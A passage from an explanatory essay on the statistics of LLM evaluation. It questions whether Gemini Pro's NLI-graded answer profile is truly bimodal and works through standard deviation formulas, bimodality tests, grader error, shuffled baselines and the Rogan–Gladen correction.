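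One defence of averaging is that the steps on a scale only need to be roughly equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues this for happiness surveys, where it says the useful question is how close the scale comes to having equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments give this view some support, since people's use of wellbeing scales departed only mildly from equal steps. They then reanalysed 72 economics papers on wellbeing. Most of the results kept their direction under plausible spacings, but about 20% could change direction, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed.

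*A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* is more reassuring because it found that, with real survey data, treating ratings as numbers nearly always led to the same conclusions as using only their order. It suggests this may be because the groups were large and their ratings had similar distributions. Gemini Pro's distribution isn't similar to the others, so that reassurance doesn't apply to Hasan's comparison.

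A better defence is that the scores can be points chosen to reflect what someone wants from the model, and don't have to measure an underlying quality. A football league chooses points in this way when it gives three for a win and one for a draw. The equal spacing then means that each supported answer makes up for one contradicted answer, because together they earn 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as two neutral answers.

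Sometimes the average score is all a team needs. Suppose a team uses a model in a quiz where a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a pass scores zero. A model with 80 right and 20 wrong answers earns 60 points, and so does a model with 60 right answers and 40 passes, so the team has no reason to prefer either one.

A supported answer is much less likely to make up for a contradicted one for a health office in Sorrel Bay deciding how many fever clinics to open. If the model gives the number of dengue cases as fewer than 100 when there were 412, the office may open too few clinics, and a correct answer about chikungunya won't help the patients it turns away. Gemini Pro gave 21 more supported answers than Mistral-7B and 18 more contradicted ones. Its lead disappears if a contradicted answer does just 17% more harm than a supported answer does good.

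Averages and counts also treat all contradicted answers as equally bad. If the correct number of dengue cases is 412, answers of 410 and 40 would both count as contradictions, although only the second would be likely to change how many clinics the town opens. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) instead gave larger penalties for more serious errors when it graded four models on 31 prompts about Saudi dialect and culture. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but didn't have the best average, because some of its errors were severe and fell on prompts worth many points.

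## What does the standard deviation reveal, and when is a profile bimodal?

Supported and contradicted answers cancel out in the mean, but both can raise the standard deviation (SD). The three invented models all have a mean of 4.2, but their SDs differ. The SD is 0.98 for the model with 60 supported and 40 neutral answers, 1.33 for the one with 70 supported, 20 neutral and 10 contradicted, and 1.60 for the one with 80 supported and 20 contradicted. If a tester published the SD next to the mean, readers could tell the three apart.

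The standard deviation is less informative about the number of peaks in a score distribution. Gemini Pro has the largest standard deviation of the four models Hasan evaluated, but its distribution has only one peak.

### How the label rates determine the SD

The variance is easiest to get from the label rates by starting with distances from 3 instead of from the mean. A neutral answer is 0 points from 3, and a supported or contradicted answer is 2 points from it, so the average squared distance from 3 is 4(e + c).

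That is too large if the mean isn't 3. The average squared distance from any point equals the variance plus the square of the gap between that point and the mean. Here the gap is M − 3, or 2(e − c), and its square is 4(e − c)². Subtracting it gives:

variance = 4(e + c) − 4(e − c)² = 4[(e + c) − (e − c)²]

For Gemini Pro, e + c is 0.65 and e − c is −0.21, so the variance is:

4 × (0.65 − 0.0441) = 2.4236

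The square root is 1.557. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 multiplies this by √(100/99), or about 1.005, which gives Hasan's 1.565. The same steps work for the other models:

| Model | e + c | e − c | Variance | SD | SD when dividing by 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.65 | −0.21 | 2.424 | 1.557 | 1.565 |
| Llama 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.750 | 0.866 | 0.870 |
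| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.904 |

### Recovering the rates from the mean and SD

The formula also works backwards. The mean gives the difference between the two rates, d = e − c, and the variance then gives their sum, k = e + c. Knowing both the sum and the difference of two numbers is enough to find them:

- d = (M − 3)/2
- k = variance/4 + d²
- e = (k + d)/2
- c = (k − d)/2

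Suppose Hasan had published only Gemini Pro's mean of 2.58 and SD of 1.565. The difference d is −0.21. Squaring the SD and multiplying by 99/100 gives a variance of 2.425, so k is 2.425/4 + 0.0441, or 0.650. The entailment rate is (0.650 − 0.21)/2 = 0.22, the contradiction rate is (0.650 + 0.21)/2 = 0.43, and the remaining 0.35 is neutral.

The mean alone was consistent with any contradiction rate from 21% to 60.5%, and the SD narrows this to a single value. A reader who didn't know about the division by 99 would still get 22% and 43% after rounding.

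This works for any three different scores, as long as the reader knows what they are. It doesn't work with four or more possible scores, because several sets of rates can then give the same mean and SD. It also fails if the tester first averages the claim scores within each answer, since answers can then score 2.6 or 4.1 as well as 1, 3 and 5.

### When is an SD large?

On the 1, 3, 5 scale, an SD above 1 means that the model has both supported and contradicted answers. If there are no contradicted answers, the variance formula reduces to 4e(1 − e), which is never more than 1. If there are no supported answers it reduces to 4c(1 − c), with the same limit. (If the software divides by 99, the limit is 1.005.)

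A higher standard deviation (SD) requires more supported answers and more contradicted ones. If m is the smaller of the two rates and is at most a quarter, the variance can't exceed 1 + 8m. An SD of 1.5 therefore requires at least 15% of answers to be supported and at least 15% to be contradicted, whatever the mean.

An SD below 1 is less informative. Mistral-7B has an SD of 0.90 and both supported and contradicted answers, though only one supported answer. GPT-4 has contradicted answers but no supported ones, and its SD is 0.97. A model with 94 supported and 6 contradicted answers has a slightly lower SD of 0.95, because its mean of 4.76 is close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for spread.

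One way to allow for this is to compare the variance with the largest variance possible for the same mean. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) proves that the variance reaches this maximum only when at most one score lies between the ends of the scale. For example, changing two neutral 3s to a 1 and a 5 raises the variance without changing the mean. Any two scores that lie between the ends can be moved apart by equal amounts with the same effect.

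With no neutral answers, e + c is 1 and the variance is 4[1 − (e − c)²]. In terms of the mean, this is:

largest variance = (5 − M)(M − 1)

For Gemini Pro it is 2.42 × 1.58, or 3.82. The actual variance of 2.42 is 0.63 of that.

| Model | Variance | Largest variance for its mean | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 2.424 | 3.824 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 0.942 | 3.422 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.810 | 3.770 | 0.21 |
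| Llama 3 | 0.750 | 3.750 | 0.20 |

Gemini Pro stands out more by this fraction, which is 2.3 times GPT-4's, than by its standard deviation, which is 1.6 times GPT-4's.

The fraction also has a weakness. It equals 1 for any model without neutral answers, so a model with 99 supported answers and 1 contradicted answer scores the same as one with 50 of each. *Inequality measurement for bounded variables* treats this as desirable and proposes a rule that ranks all distributions with the maximum inequality for their mean as equal, whatever that mean is. That may suit comparisons of inequality between countries, but a health office would care a great deal whether 1 or 50 answers in 100 were contradicted. The fraction is also useless on tests with only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, because every model then scores 1.

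Comparing the variance of the scores with the maximum possible for their mean can be more useful when each answer contains several claims. Mestdagh shows that if a score is the share of successes in several independent tries, its variance is the maximum divided by the number of tries. If every answer contains four claims, and each claim has the same chance of being supported, independently of the others, the variance of the answers' scores should be about a quarter of the maximum. A fraction near 1 would mean that the claims in an answer tend to be right or wrong together.

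### What can the SD miss?

On a five-point scale, very different sets of scores can have the same mean and SD. Here are three sets of 16 scores, each with a mean of 3 and an SD of 1:

| Set | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Set A has two equal peaks and no extreme scores. In set B, three-quarters of the scores are in the middle and 12.5% are at each end. Set C has a single peak and tapers off on both sides. If a score of 1 meant a dangerously wrong answer, only the model in set A would be safe, but a reader could not tell that from the mean and SD.

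Another problem is that the SD depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. Ruedin (2023), in *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, notes that several researchers have questioned whether the SD is appropriate for ordered rating scales.

Readers can also confuse two kinds of SD. The SD discussed so far measures how much a model's answers differ from one another, but benchmark reports often give the SD of a total score over repeated runs of the test. If a model gives the same answers every time, half of them supported and half contradicted, its mean is 3 on every run. The SD over runs is then 0, while the SD across its answers is 2, the largest the scale allows.

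Both kinds of SD can appear in the same paper. *Measuring What Matters Beyond Text* (Ali, Mollá-Aliod and Naseem, 2026) analyses human ratings of news summaries and builds a formula to predict overall quality. The ratings for factual consistency, on a scale from 1 to 5, have an SD of 1.412. The weight the formula gives to factual consistency within its text score has an SD of 0.0085 over 50 repetitions with different splits of the data. This small SD shows that the weight is stable, but it doesn't measure how much the summaries differ in accuracy.

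### Does Gemini Pro have two peaks?

Of Gemini Pro's 100 answers, 43 scored 1, 35 scored 3 and 22 scored 5. The counts fall as the score rises, so the distribution has one peak, at 1, and is not bimodal. Hasan calls it bimodal because Gemini Pro has the highest entailment rate and the highest contradiction rate of the four models, but the number of peaks depends only on Gemini Pro's own scores, not on how they compare with other models'.

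The SD that Hasan cites as confirmation is compatible with this. If a model's answers were spread evenly over the three labels, there would be no peak, and the SD would be 1.63, higher than Gemini Pro's 1.56. On this scale, a distribution without a dip in the middle can have an SD as high as 5/3, or about 1.67, so only a higher SD would prove that there were two peaks.

Gemini Pro's profile would have a second peak if the model had given fewer neutral answers than supported ones. It gave 35 neutral and 22 supported answers, so the classifier would have had to label seven of the neutral answers as supported to produce a second peak.

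Gemini Pro might still show two peaks on a much larger set of similar questions. If neutral and supported answers were really equally common, which is the borderline case, 22 or fewer of 57 such answers would be supported about 6% of the time. This one-sided p-value of about 0.06 is moderate evidence against a second peak but doesn't rule one out. With 400 questions and the same rates, the p-value would be below 0.001.

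Chance can also produce a false second peak. Durvasula (2026), in *Modal logic*, warns linguists against inferring categories of speech sounds from the peaks in their measurements, largely because of sampling error. If all three labels were equally likely, neutral would still be the rarest in about three out of ten tests of 100 questions, and each of those tests would seem to show two peaks.

One precaution is to ignore small differences. Ruedin's software can sort distributions into shapes, including L for a single peak on the left, U for peaks at both ends and F for flat, and the user chooses how large a difference must be to count. Gemini Pro's shape is an L when differences of up to 5 percentage points are ignored and flat when the limit is 15 points, but it isn't a U at any setting.

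### Does the number of peaks matter?

A profile can be bimodal without including many contradicted answers. A model with 92 supported, 3 neutral and 5 contradicted answers has a technically bimodal profile, because neutral is its rarest label. A model with 33 supported, 34 neutral and 33 contradicted answers doesn't, but far more of its answers conflict with the reference.

A model's scores can have a single peak even when its answers are of more than one kind. Men and women differ in average height, but the difference is too small for their combined distribution to have two peaks. Gemini Pro's counts could likewise come from two very different sets of 50 questions, one with 43 contradicted and 7 neutral answers and the other with 22 supported and 28 neutral answers.

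"Split profile" therefore describes Gemini Pro better than "bimodal". The model has many supported and many contradicted answers, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust it.

### Do the standard tests for two peaks work here?

Statisticians have several measures for detecting two peaks, but most of them suit measurements on a continuous scale, such as reaction times. With three labels they can be badly misleading. This table applies three of them to Hasan's counts:

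| Model | Highest count | Bimodality coefficient | Dip | Agreement (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Contradicted | 0.66 | 0.175 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | Neutral | 1.00 | 0.190 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | Neutral | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 | Neutral | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

None of the four models' profiles has two peaks. A higher bimodality coefficient, a larger dip or a lower A is supposed to indicate two peaks.

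**Sarle's bimodality coefficient** combines two properties of a distribution. Skewness measures how lopsided it is. Kurtosis depends on how much of the spread comes from scores far from the mean, and is low when the scores form two equal groups with nothing between them. For large samples the coefficient is:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

A continuous uniform distribution has a bimodality coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.56, and people usually read anything higher as a sign of two peaks. Gemini Pro's profile has a skewness of 0.38 and a kurtosis of 1.74, which gives a coefficient of 1.147/1.743 = 0.66, so it counts as bimodal by this rule.

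But so are the other three models, and Gemini Pro has the lowest coefficient of the four. GPT-4 and Llama 3 score 1, the maximum, because their answers have only two different labels, and any distribution with two values scores 1. The coefficient doesn't reflect that neutral and contradicted are next to each other on the scale.

The 5/9 benchmark is also wrong for three labels. An even spread over three labels has a coefficient of 0.67, so it would count as bimodal. If a model has equal numbers of supported and contradicted answers, its coefficient equals its committed share. A model with 30 supported, 40 neutral and 30 contradicted answers therefore scores 0.60 and exceeds the benchmark, although its only peak is in the middle.

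Skewed data can make the bimodality coefficient misleading even on longer scales. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) created four sets of 100 values between 1 and 11. A heavily skewed set with one peak got a higher coefficient than a very similar set with an added second peak. They also point out that nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution, so it has no proper significance test.

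Some programs report ordinary kurtosis and others report excess kurtosis, which is 3 lower. Pfister and colleagues' formula, which corrects for sample size, uses excess kurtosis. It gives 0.63 for Gemini Pro and 0.96 for GPT-4. Someone who entered ordinary kurtosis by mistake would get about 0.24 for Gemini Pro and conclude that its profile was clearly not bimodal.

**Hartigan's dip test** starts from a curve that shows, for each value, the share of scores at or below it. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that stays closest to the data's curve, and *Sparse clusterability* defines the dip as the largest gap between the two.

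With only three labels, the data curve rises only in jumps. GPT-4's curve jumps by 38 percentage points at a score of 1 and by 62 points at 3. A single-peaked curve can jump only at its peak. If its peak is at 3, it has to rise gradually past 1, and it stays closest to the data by passing halfway up the 38-point jump. That leaves a gap of 19 points, or a dip of 0.19. For Gemini Pro, the closest single-peaked curve has its peak at 1 and passes halfway up the 35-point jump at 3, which leaves a dip of 0.175.

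The usual software judges whether a dip is too large to be chance by comparing it with the dips in random samples from a continuous uniform distribution. The reference table in Maechler and Ringach (2025), *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, comes from about a million simulated samples of each size. With 100 continuous values, a dip above 0.05 is rare. The dips for all four models are far above that, so the test would indicate more than one peak for each model.

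The test is detecting the gaps between the labels. In the software's manual, the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1 get a p-value of 0. That makes sense for measurements that could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1, but an NLI label can't fall between neutral and contradicted. Comparing the neutral count with the supported count, as above, avoids the problem.

Pfister and colleagues suggest using the coefficient and the dip test together and being more confident when they agree. Here they agree on all four models, but they are wrong each time. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2013) reports simulations that mixed two groups of responses. The distance between the groups affected the measures more than the proportion of responses in each. This is a further difficulty because, on an NLI scale, the distances are fixed and only the proportions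 differ between models.

**Van der Eijk's measure of agreement**, A, suits ordered labels better. It was designed for surveys and needs only the count for each label. A is 1 if all answers have the same label, 0 if they are evenly spread, and −1 if half are at each end of the scale (Ruedin 2026, *Calculate Concentration and Dispersion in Ordered Rating Scales*).

The method divides the counts into layers. For Gemini Pro's counts of 43, 35 and 22:

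1. Take 22 answers from each label. These 66 answers are evenly spread, so their agreement is 0.
2. That leaves 21 contradicted and 13 neutral answers. Take 13 from each. These 26 answers fill two neighbouring labels out of three, which gives an agreement of 0.5.
3. The last 8 answers are all contradicted, so their agreement is 1.

Weighting each layer by its number of answers gives A:

(66 × 0 + 26 × 0.5 + 8 × 1) / 100 = 0.21

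This is much lower than for the other three models, so Gemini Pro is the most divided as measured by A. Its A is still above 0, the value for an even spread, so its answers are closer to agreement than an even spread would be. By comparison, a model with 40 supported, 20 neutral and 40 contradicted answers has an A of −0.4.

However, A doesn't depend on which end of the scale has more answers. Swapping Gemini Pro's supported and contradicted counts would make it a much better model but leave A unchanged. A profile with a positive A can also have a second peak, because one very large peak can outweigh a small one.

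### What do two real peaks look like?

Some low scores among many high ones may form a tail, in which scores become rarer as they get worse, rather than a second peak. *BEATS* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) put 901 questions designed to reveal bias to five since-superseded models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the models graded the answers from 1 to 10. About 82% of the answers scored 7 or more for factual accuracy, with a tail reaching down to about 2. On a separate scale, 75% of the answers had a low risk of misinformation, 20% medium and 5% high. These shares fall steadily, as Gemini Pro's do, although such broad bands could hide a small second peak.

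The news summaries that Ali and colleagues analysed do have two peaks. They call the summaries "multimodal", but this means that they combine text and pictures, and has nothing to do with peaks. The ratings come from an existing benchmark in which people scored summaries from nine models. One of the scales was consistency, meaning how well the facts in the summary matched the original article:

| Consistency rating | Number of summaries | Share | Average overall quality |
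|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 14.4% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 58 | 3.7% | 2.17 |
| 3 | 52 | 3.3% | 2.97 |
| 4 | 290 | 18.6% | 3.73 |
| 5 | 937 | 60.0% | 4.24 |

The scores have a large peak at 5, a smaller one at 1 and a deep dip between them. More than four times as many summaries scored 1 as scored 3, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The published mean of 4.044 would give little hint of this. Fluency has a similar mean, 4.156, but its SD is only 0.631, compared with 1.412 for consistency. The SD is therefore a good reason to look at the consistency scores more closely, but it can't establish their shape, which has to be read from the table of counts. Gemini Pro has a higher SD, 1.565, but only one peak. A is no better a guide to shape, since it is about 0.39 for the consistency ratings, higher than Gemini Pro's 0.21.

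Ali and colleagues interpret the two peaks as two kinds of summary, those that are factually sound and those with obvious hallucinations. They also argue that a factual error is a "deal-breaker" that ruins a summary's overall rating. Of the summaries rated 1 for consistency, 93% scored 2 or less overall and none scored 4 or more, which fits that view. But average overall quality rises gradually with consistency, without the sudden jump we would expect from a threshold.

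The two peaks also don't show that any single model's ratings are bimodal, because the ratings combine all nine models. The low peak could come mainly from a few weak models and the high peak from the others. Hasan's counts don't have this problem because they are separate for each model.

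## Could the grader or the length of answers produce the split?

One small NLI classifier labelled 22 of Gemini Pro's answers supported and 43 contradicted, so some of the split could come from its mistakes. If all 100 answers were neutral but the classifier labelled 20 supported and 40 contradicted, the profile would look much like Gemini Pro's.

But the same classifier graded the other three models and labeled only one of their 300 answers as supported. Its mistakes can explain the split only if they were far more common on Gemini Pro's answers. That could happen if Gemini Pro wrote differently, for example more briefly.

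### Which mistakes do NLI classifiers make?

This table gives invented answers about Sorrel Bay, where the reference reports 412 dengue cases in 2019. A given classifier may grade any of them correctly.

| Difficulty | Answer | Sensible label | Likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reference | "There were more than 400 cases", when the figure is deep inside a long report | Supported | Neutral or contradicted |
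| Extra detail | "There were 412 cases, mostly in children" | Supported, for the count | Neutral |
| Different wording | "412" | Supported | Neutral |
| Rounding | "There were about 400 cases" | Supported | Contradicted |
| Negation | "There were no fewer than 400 cases" | Supported | Contradicted |
| Reported speech | "A newspaper first reported fewer than 100 cases" | Neutral | Contradicted |
| Different subject | "Port Ellery had 90 cases" | Neutral | Contradicted |

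Classifiers have trouble with long references partly because of how they are trained. Most NLI datasets pair texts of only one or a few sentences (*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, 2022), while a health report can run to many pages. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) tested a classifier trained on the same sentence pairs as *bart-large-mnli*, and its accuracy fell sharply once the premise was longer than 150 words. In *Natural Language Inference in Context* (2020), the best model, also a version of BART, was right 65% of the time on texts under 500 words and 40% of the time on texts over 3,000 words. Guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time. The models in that test did about equally well on all three labels, so a long text may cause errors toward any of them.

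Extra detail and different wording mostly make an answer lose its supported label. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave NLI classifiers pairs of correct answers to the same question. For pairs of very different length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", the average similarity score was only 0.29. It was 0.27 for a full sentence paired with a bare answer such as "Paris". We can't tell from these scores whether neutral or contradicted was rated higher instead, but neutral is more likely. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used GPT-4o to reword summaries without changing their meaning, and an NLI check found few contradictions after paraphrasing or simplifying.

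Negation is more likely to produce a false contradiction. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), crowdworkers asked to write contradictory sentences often used words such as "no", "never" and "nothing". Such clues are enough to correctly label more than half of the data behind *bart-large-mnli*. A classifier can therefore learn to associate the word "no" with contradiction instead of comparing the facts.

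The evidence on rounding and reported speech comes from large language models, which make similar mistakes. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two as graders. Llama 3.3 often labeled claims false because of rounding until the prompt allowed for it, and most of the claims that Qwen3 labeled false had only minor rounding differences. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her", which doesn't commit the writer to the claim that Bob was looking for her. Models were only about 65% accurate at telling whether a statement was asserted. Treating a reported claim as asserted can add to both sides of a split, because a neutral answer is then graded as supported or contradicted depending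 on what the reported claim was.

### How many contradictions does the classifier find between unrelated texts?

The most direct evidence on *bart-large-mnli* comes from *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), which used it to grade five small open models on 11,528 questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions such as what people do first when they wake up. The references were the replies people had posted, with a median of 14 per question. *RECOM* split each model's answer into sentences, used the classifier to compare every sentence with every reply, and averaged the labels.

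They then repeated the grading with the answers shuffled, so that the classifier compared each question's replies with an answer to some other question. An answer about breakfast neither supports nor contradicts a reply about video games, so almost all of the labels should have been neutral. But the classifier labelled about 24% of the replies contradicted and only 0.5% supported.

| Model | Average words per answer | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted when shuffled |
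|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 3.6% | 35.9% | 32% |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 3.2% | 34.3% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 2.2% | 21.8% | 16% |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 2.3% | 23.8% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 1.9% | 27.8% | 25% |

Krishnappa and colleagues compare all five models with the 24% average for shuffled answers and find no clear difference in contradiction between real and shuffled answers. On that comparison, Mistral-7B contradicts people less often than chance. But each model's real rate is 3 to 6 points above its own shuffled baseline. The classifier therefore detects some disagreement, but most of each model's contradiction rate would remain if its answers were about something else.

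A likely reason is that the classifier can't tell whether two texts are about the same thing. One of Falcon3-10B's answers was, in full, "Brushing my teeth." That would conflict with a reply about playing a game if both described the same person at the same moment.

The 24% figure may not apply to Hasan's health questions. The Reddit questions mostly ask for opinions and personal habits, so two answers can contradict each other without either being wrong. For example, one person may start the day by brushing their teeth and another by checking their phone. The replies also include jokes and anecdotes, which are very different from the texts the classifier was trained on.

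The choice of reference also affects the results a great deal. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), used the same classifier and nearly the same questions, but compared each answer with a single summary of the replies. Contradiction rates were only 4% to 7%. Mistral-7B's was 4.3%, about a fifth of its rate in the later version, and its entailment rate was 8.7%, compared with 2.2% in the later version. The two versions didn't use identical answers, but the difference is so large that most of it probably comes from the references and the scoring.

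### Could short answers explain Gemini Pro's profile?

Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-10B wrote the shortest answers in RECOM and had both the highest entailment rates and the highest contradiction rates. Gemini Pro differs from Hasan's other models in the same way.

The two models with these high contradiction rates also had the highest rates when their answers were shuffled, so greater disagreement with the replies can't explain the high rates. Qwen2.5-7B's rate is 14 points above Mistral-7B's with the real answers and 16 points above it with the shuffled ones, so the whole gap remains even when the answers have nothing to do with the question.

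Length is a plausible cause. A short answer often makes one definite claim, while a longer one adds qualifications and side remarks that the classifier can label neutral. But five models are too few to prove it. Llama-3.1-8B writes the longest answers yet has a higher contradiction rate than Mistral-7B or Granite, so something else about the writing must matter too. When Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length in BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are, the largest difference between models fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. They don't report the same adjustment for the NLI labels.

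Hasan gives no answer lengths, so we can't tell whether Gemini Pro's answers were shorter. They were the least similar to the reference passages, which could be because they were short, but there are many other possible reasons.

Length would also need to affect support much more than it seems to have done in RECOM, where the highest entailment rate was only about twice the lowest. By contrast, Gemini Pro had 22 supported answers, and the other three models had one between them. The effect could be larger for factual questions, because a short answer that states only a correct fact follows from the passage, but a paragraph that adds a detail the passage doesn't cover does not. GPT-4 seems more likely to have written long answers than to have got nothing right in 100 attempts. If the other models did write longer answers, they may have stated as many right and wrong facts as Gemini Pro, but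 in answers that the classifier labelled neutral.

### Do graders agree with people about contradictions?

The evidence for NLI classifiers is discouraging. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used a different small classifier to grade 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, and one person rated 51 of them for faithfulness. The average entailment score correlated with these ratings at 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53).

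The contradiction score did worse. A high human rating meant a faithful summary, so a useful contradiction score should go down as the rating goes up. The correlation between the two was not statistically significant, and most of its interval, from −0.05 to 0.48, was positive. Summaries with more contradiction also tended to get better ratings for balance, although Williams suggests that contradiction scores are good at detecting one-sided reporting.

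Classifiers can do better when they only have to recognise right answers. In *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025), people judged whether 3,000 answers matched the reference, and an NLI classifier agreed with them 84% of the time, the same as GPT-4o. But the test used only the probability of entailment and sorted answers into correct and incorrect, so it provides little evidence about the contradiction label.

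Large language models often agree well with people, but few validations say much about contradictions specifically:

- *EvidentialRAG* (2026) did check contradictions separately. Two people agreed on them slightly less than on three other judgements, at 0.79 on a chance-corrected scale compared with 0.81 to 0.85. Some cases depended on whether an answer asserted something or only stated it conditionally. The model's estimates for the two main measures of conflict were within two percentage points of the human ones.
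- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports agreement of 0.81 to 0.86 among two people and a model on medical claims, but puts contradicted claims in the same category as unsupported ones.
- *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) had doctors label 129 facts to test its graders. Only 19 were contradicted, too few to measure accuracy on that label precisely.

Some model graders also underuse the middle of the scale. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that they gave the verdicts for mixed or insufficient evidence too rarely, even though the prompt explained when to use them. Such a grader would label some neutral answers as supported or contradicted, which could make an ordinary profile look split.

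### How can a tester check a split?

The most important check is to have people label a sample of answers from each model without showing them the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form showed the verdict, which may have influenced people to agree with it. Hasan's 400 answers are few enough for people to label them all.

Even a large sample needs enough contradicted answers to show how often the grader catches them. If a grader caught 80% of 19 contradictions, its true catch rate could easily be 18 points higher or lower. With 100 contradictions, the margin would be about 8 points. It also helps to count mistakes in each direction separately, because they can cancel out in the overall rate. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24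 mistakes changed the overall rate by only 4 points.

Human labels can be wrong too. In *OmitEHR* (2026), which tests whether sentences from medical notes belong in a summary, two clinicians agreed on the labels for 58 sentences that GPT-5-mini labeled differently. An adjudicator chose the model's label for 26 of them.

The next check is a shuffled baseline for each model. For Hasan's data, the shuffle should pair each answer with a passage about a different disease, because two questions about the same disease may share a passage. If Gemini Pro's shuffled contradiction rate were close to its real rate of 43%, we could learn very little from the real rate.

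Grading statements taken from the references themselves is also useful as the opposite test, because nearly all of them should count as supported. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), a model grader confirmed 91.5% of the facts taken from Wikipedia. The grader was sometimes too strict and counted a fact as supported only if an answer stated it almost word for word.

If the split survives, the tester should compare answers of equal length. Setting a word limit isn't enough, since the models in RECOM all had a limit of 50 words and their average answer lengths still ranged from 12 to 33 words. The tester could instead compare only answers within a narrow range of lengths, or extract the claim that answers the question and grade only that.

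The last check is to grade the answers again with a different kind of grader. Kabongo and Guigue found that their two types of grader ranked systems differently. For toys, XRec ranked a close second of six systems on precision when a large language model graded them, but fifth when an NLI classifier did.

Large models recognise irrelevant answers much better than *bart-large-mnli* does. Three of them graded answers to 1,000 of the RECOM questions from 1 to 5 on how well each answer reflected the replies. Real answers averaged about 3, and shuffled ones averaged between 1.1 and 1.2. However, a score of 1 could mean that an answer either conflicted with the replies or ignored them, so we can't tell from these scores how often the graders would have called an irrelevant answer contradictory.

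A second grader needs testing too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found that models sometimes reported an inconsistency because they missed something stated plainly in the source. They also failed to flag claims that were true but absent from the source, perhaps because they had learned them in training.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested graders in *Can We Trust the Judges?* by planting errors in correct answers. They made five versions of each answer with more and more mistakes, starting with small ones such as changing the date of the Declaration of Independence to August 5. Graders that split an answer into claims and checked each one tracked the decline in accuracy better than models that graded the whole answer directly.

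### Correcting a contradiction rate for grader error

A hand-labelled sample makes it possible to estimate the true contradiction rate c from the observed one. Let s be the share of contradicted answers that the grader catches, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly labels contradicted. The observed rate includes both kinds:

observed rate = sc + f(1 − c)

Solving for c gives:

c = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

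This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, first published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Hasan's classifier caught 80% of contradictions and wrongly flagged 20% of other answers. Then the rates for Gemini Pro and Llama 3 would be:

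- Gemini Pro: (0.43 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.38
- Llama 3: (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.08

About 18 of Llama 3's 25 contradicted labels would be mistakes. Both models would have fewer contradictions than Hasan reports, but the gap between them would grow from 18 points to 30. If a grader makes the same mistakes on both models, the reported gap is smaller than the real one.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model grader marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers incorrect, while people marked 28.0% incorrect. The grader rejected 97% of the answers that people considered wrong, but it also rejected 15% of those they considered right, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. A tester could use these two rates to correct the grader's results on similar answers that nobody has checked by hand.

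The correction is sensitive to the estimate of f. If the classifier wrongly flagged 24% of other answers instead of 20%, the corrected rates would be 34% for Gemini Pro and 2% for Llama 3. At 30%, Llama 3's would be −10%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* also got negative rates in three of four cases where it had only three labels for estimating false alarms, and kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero.

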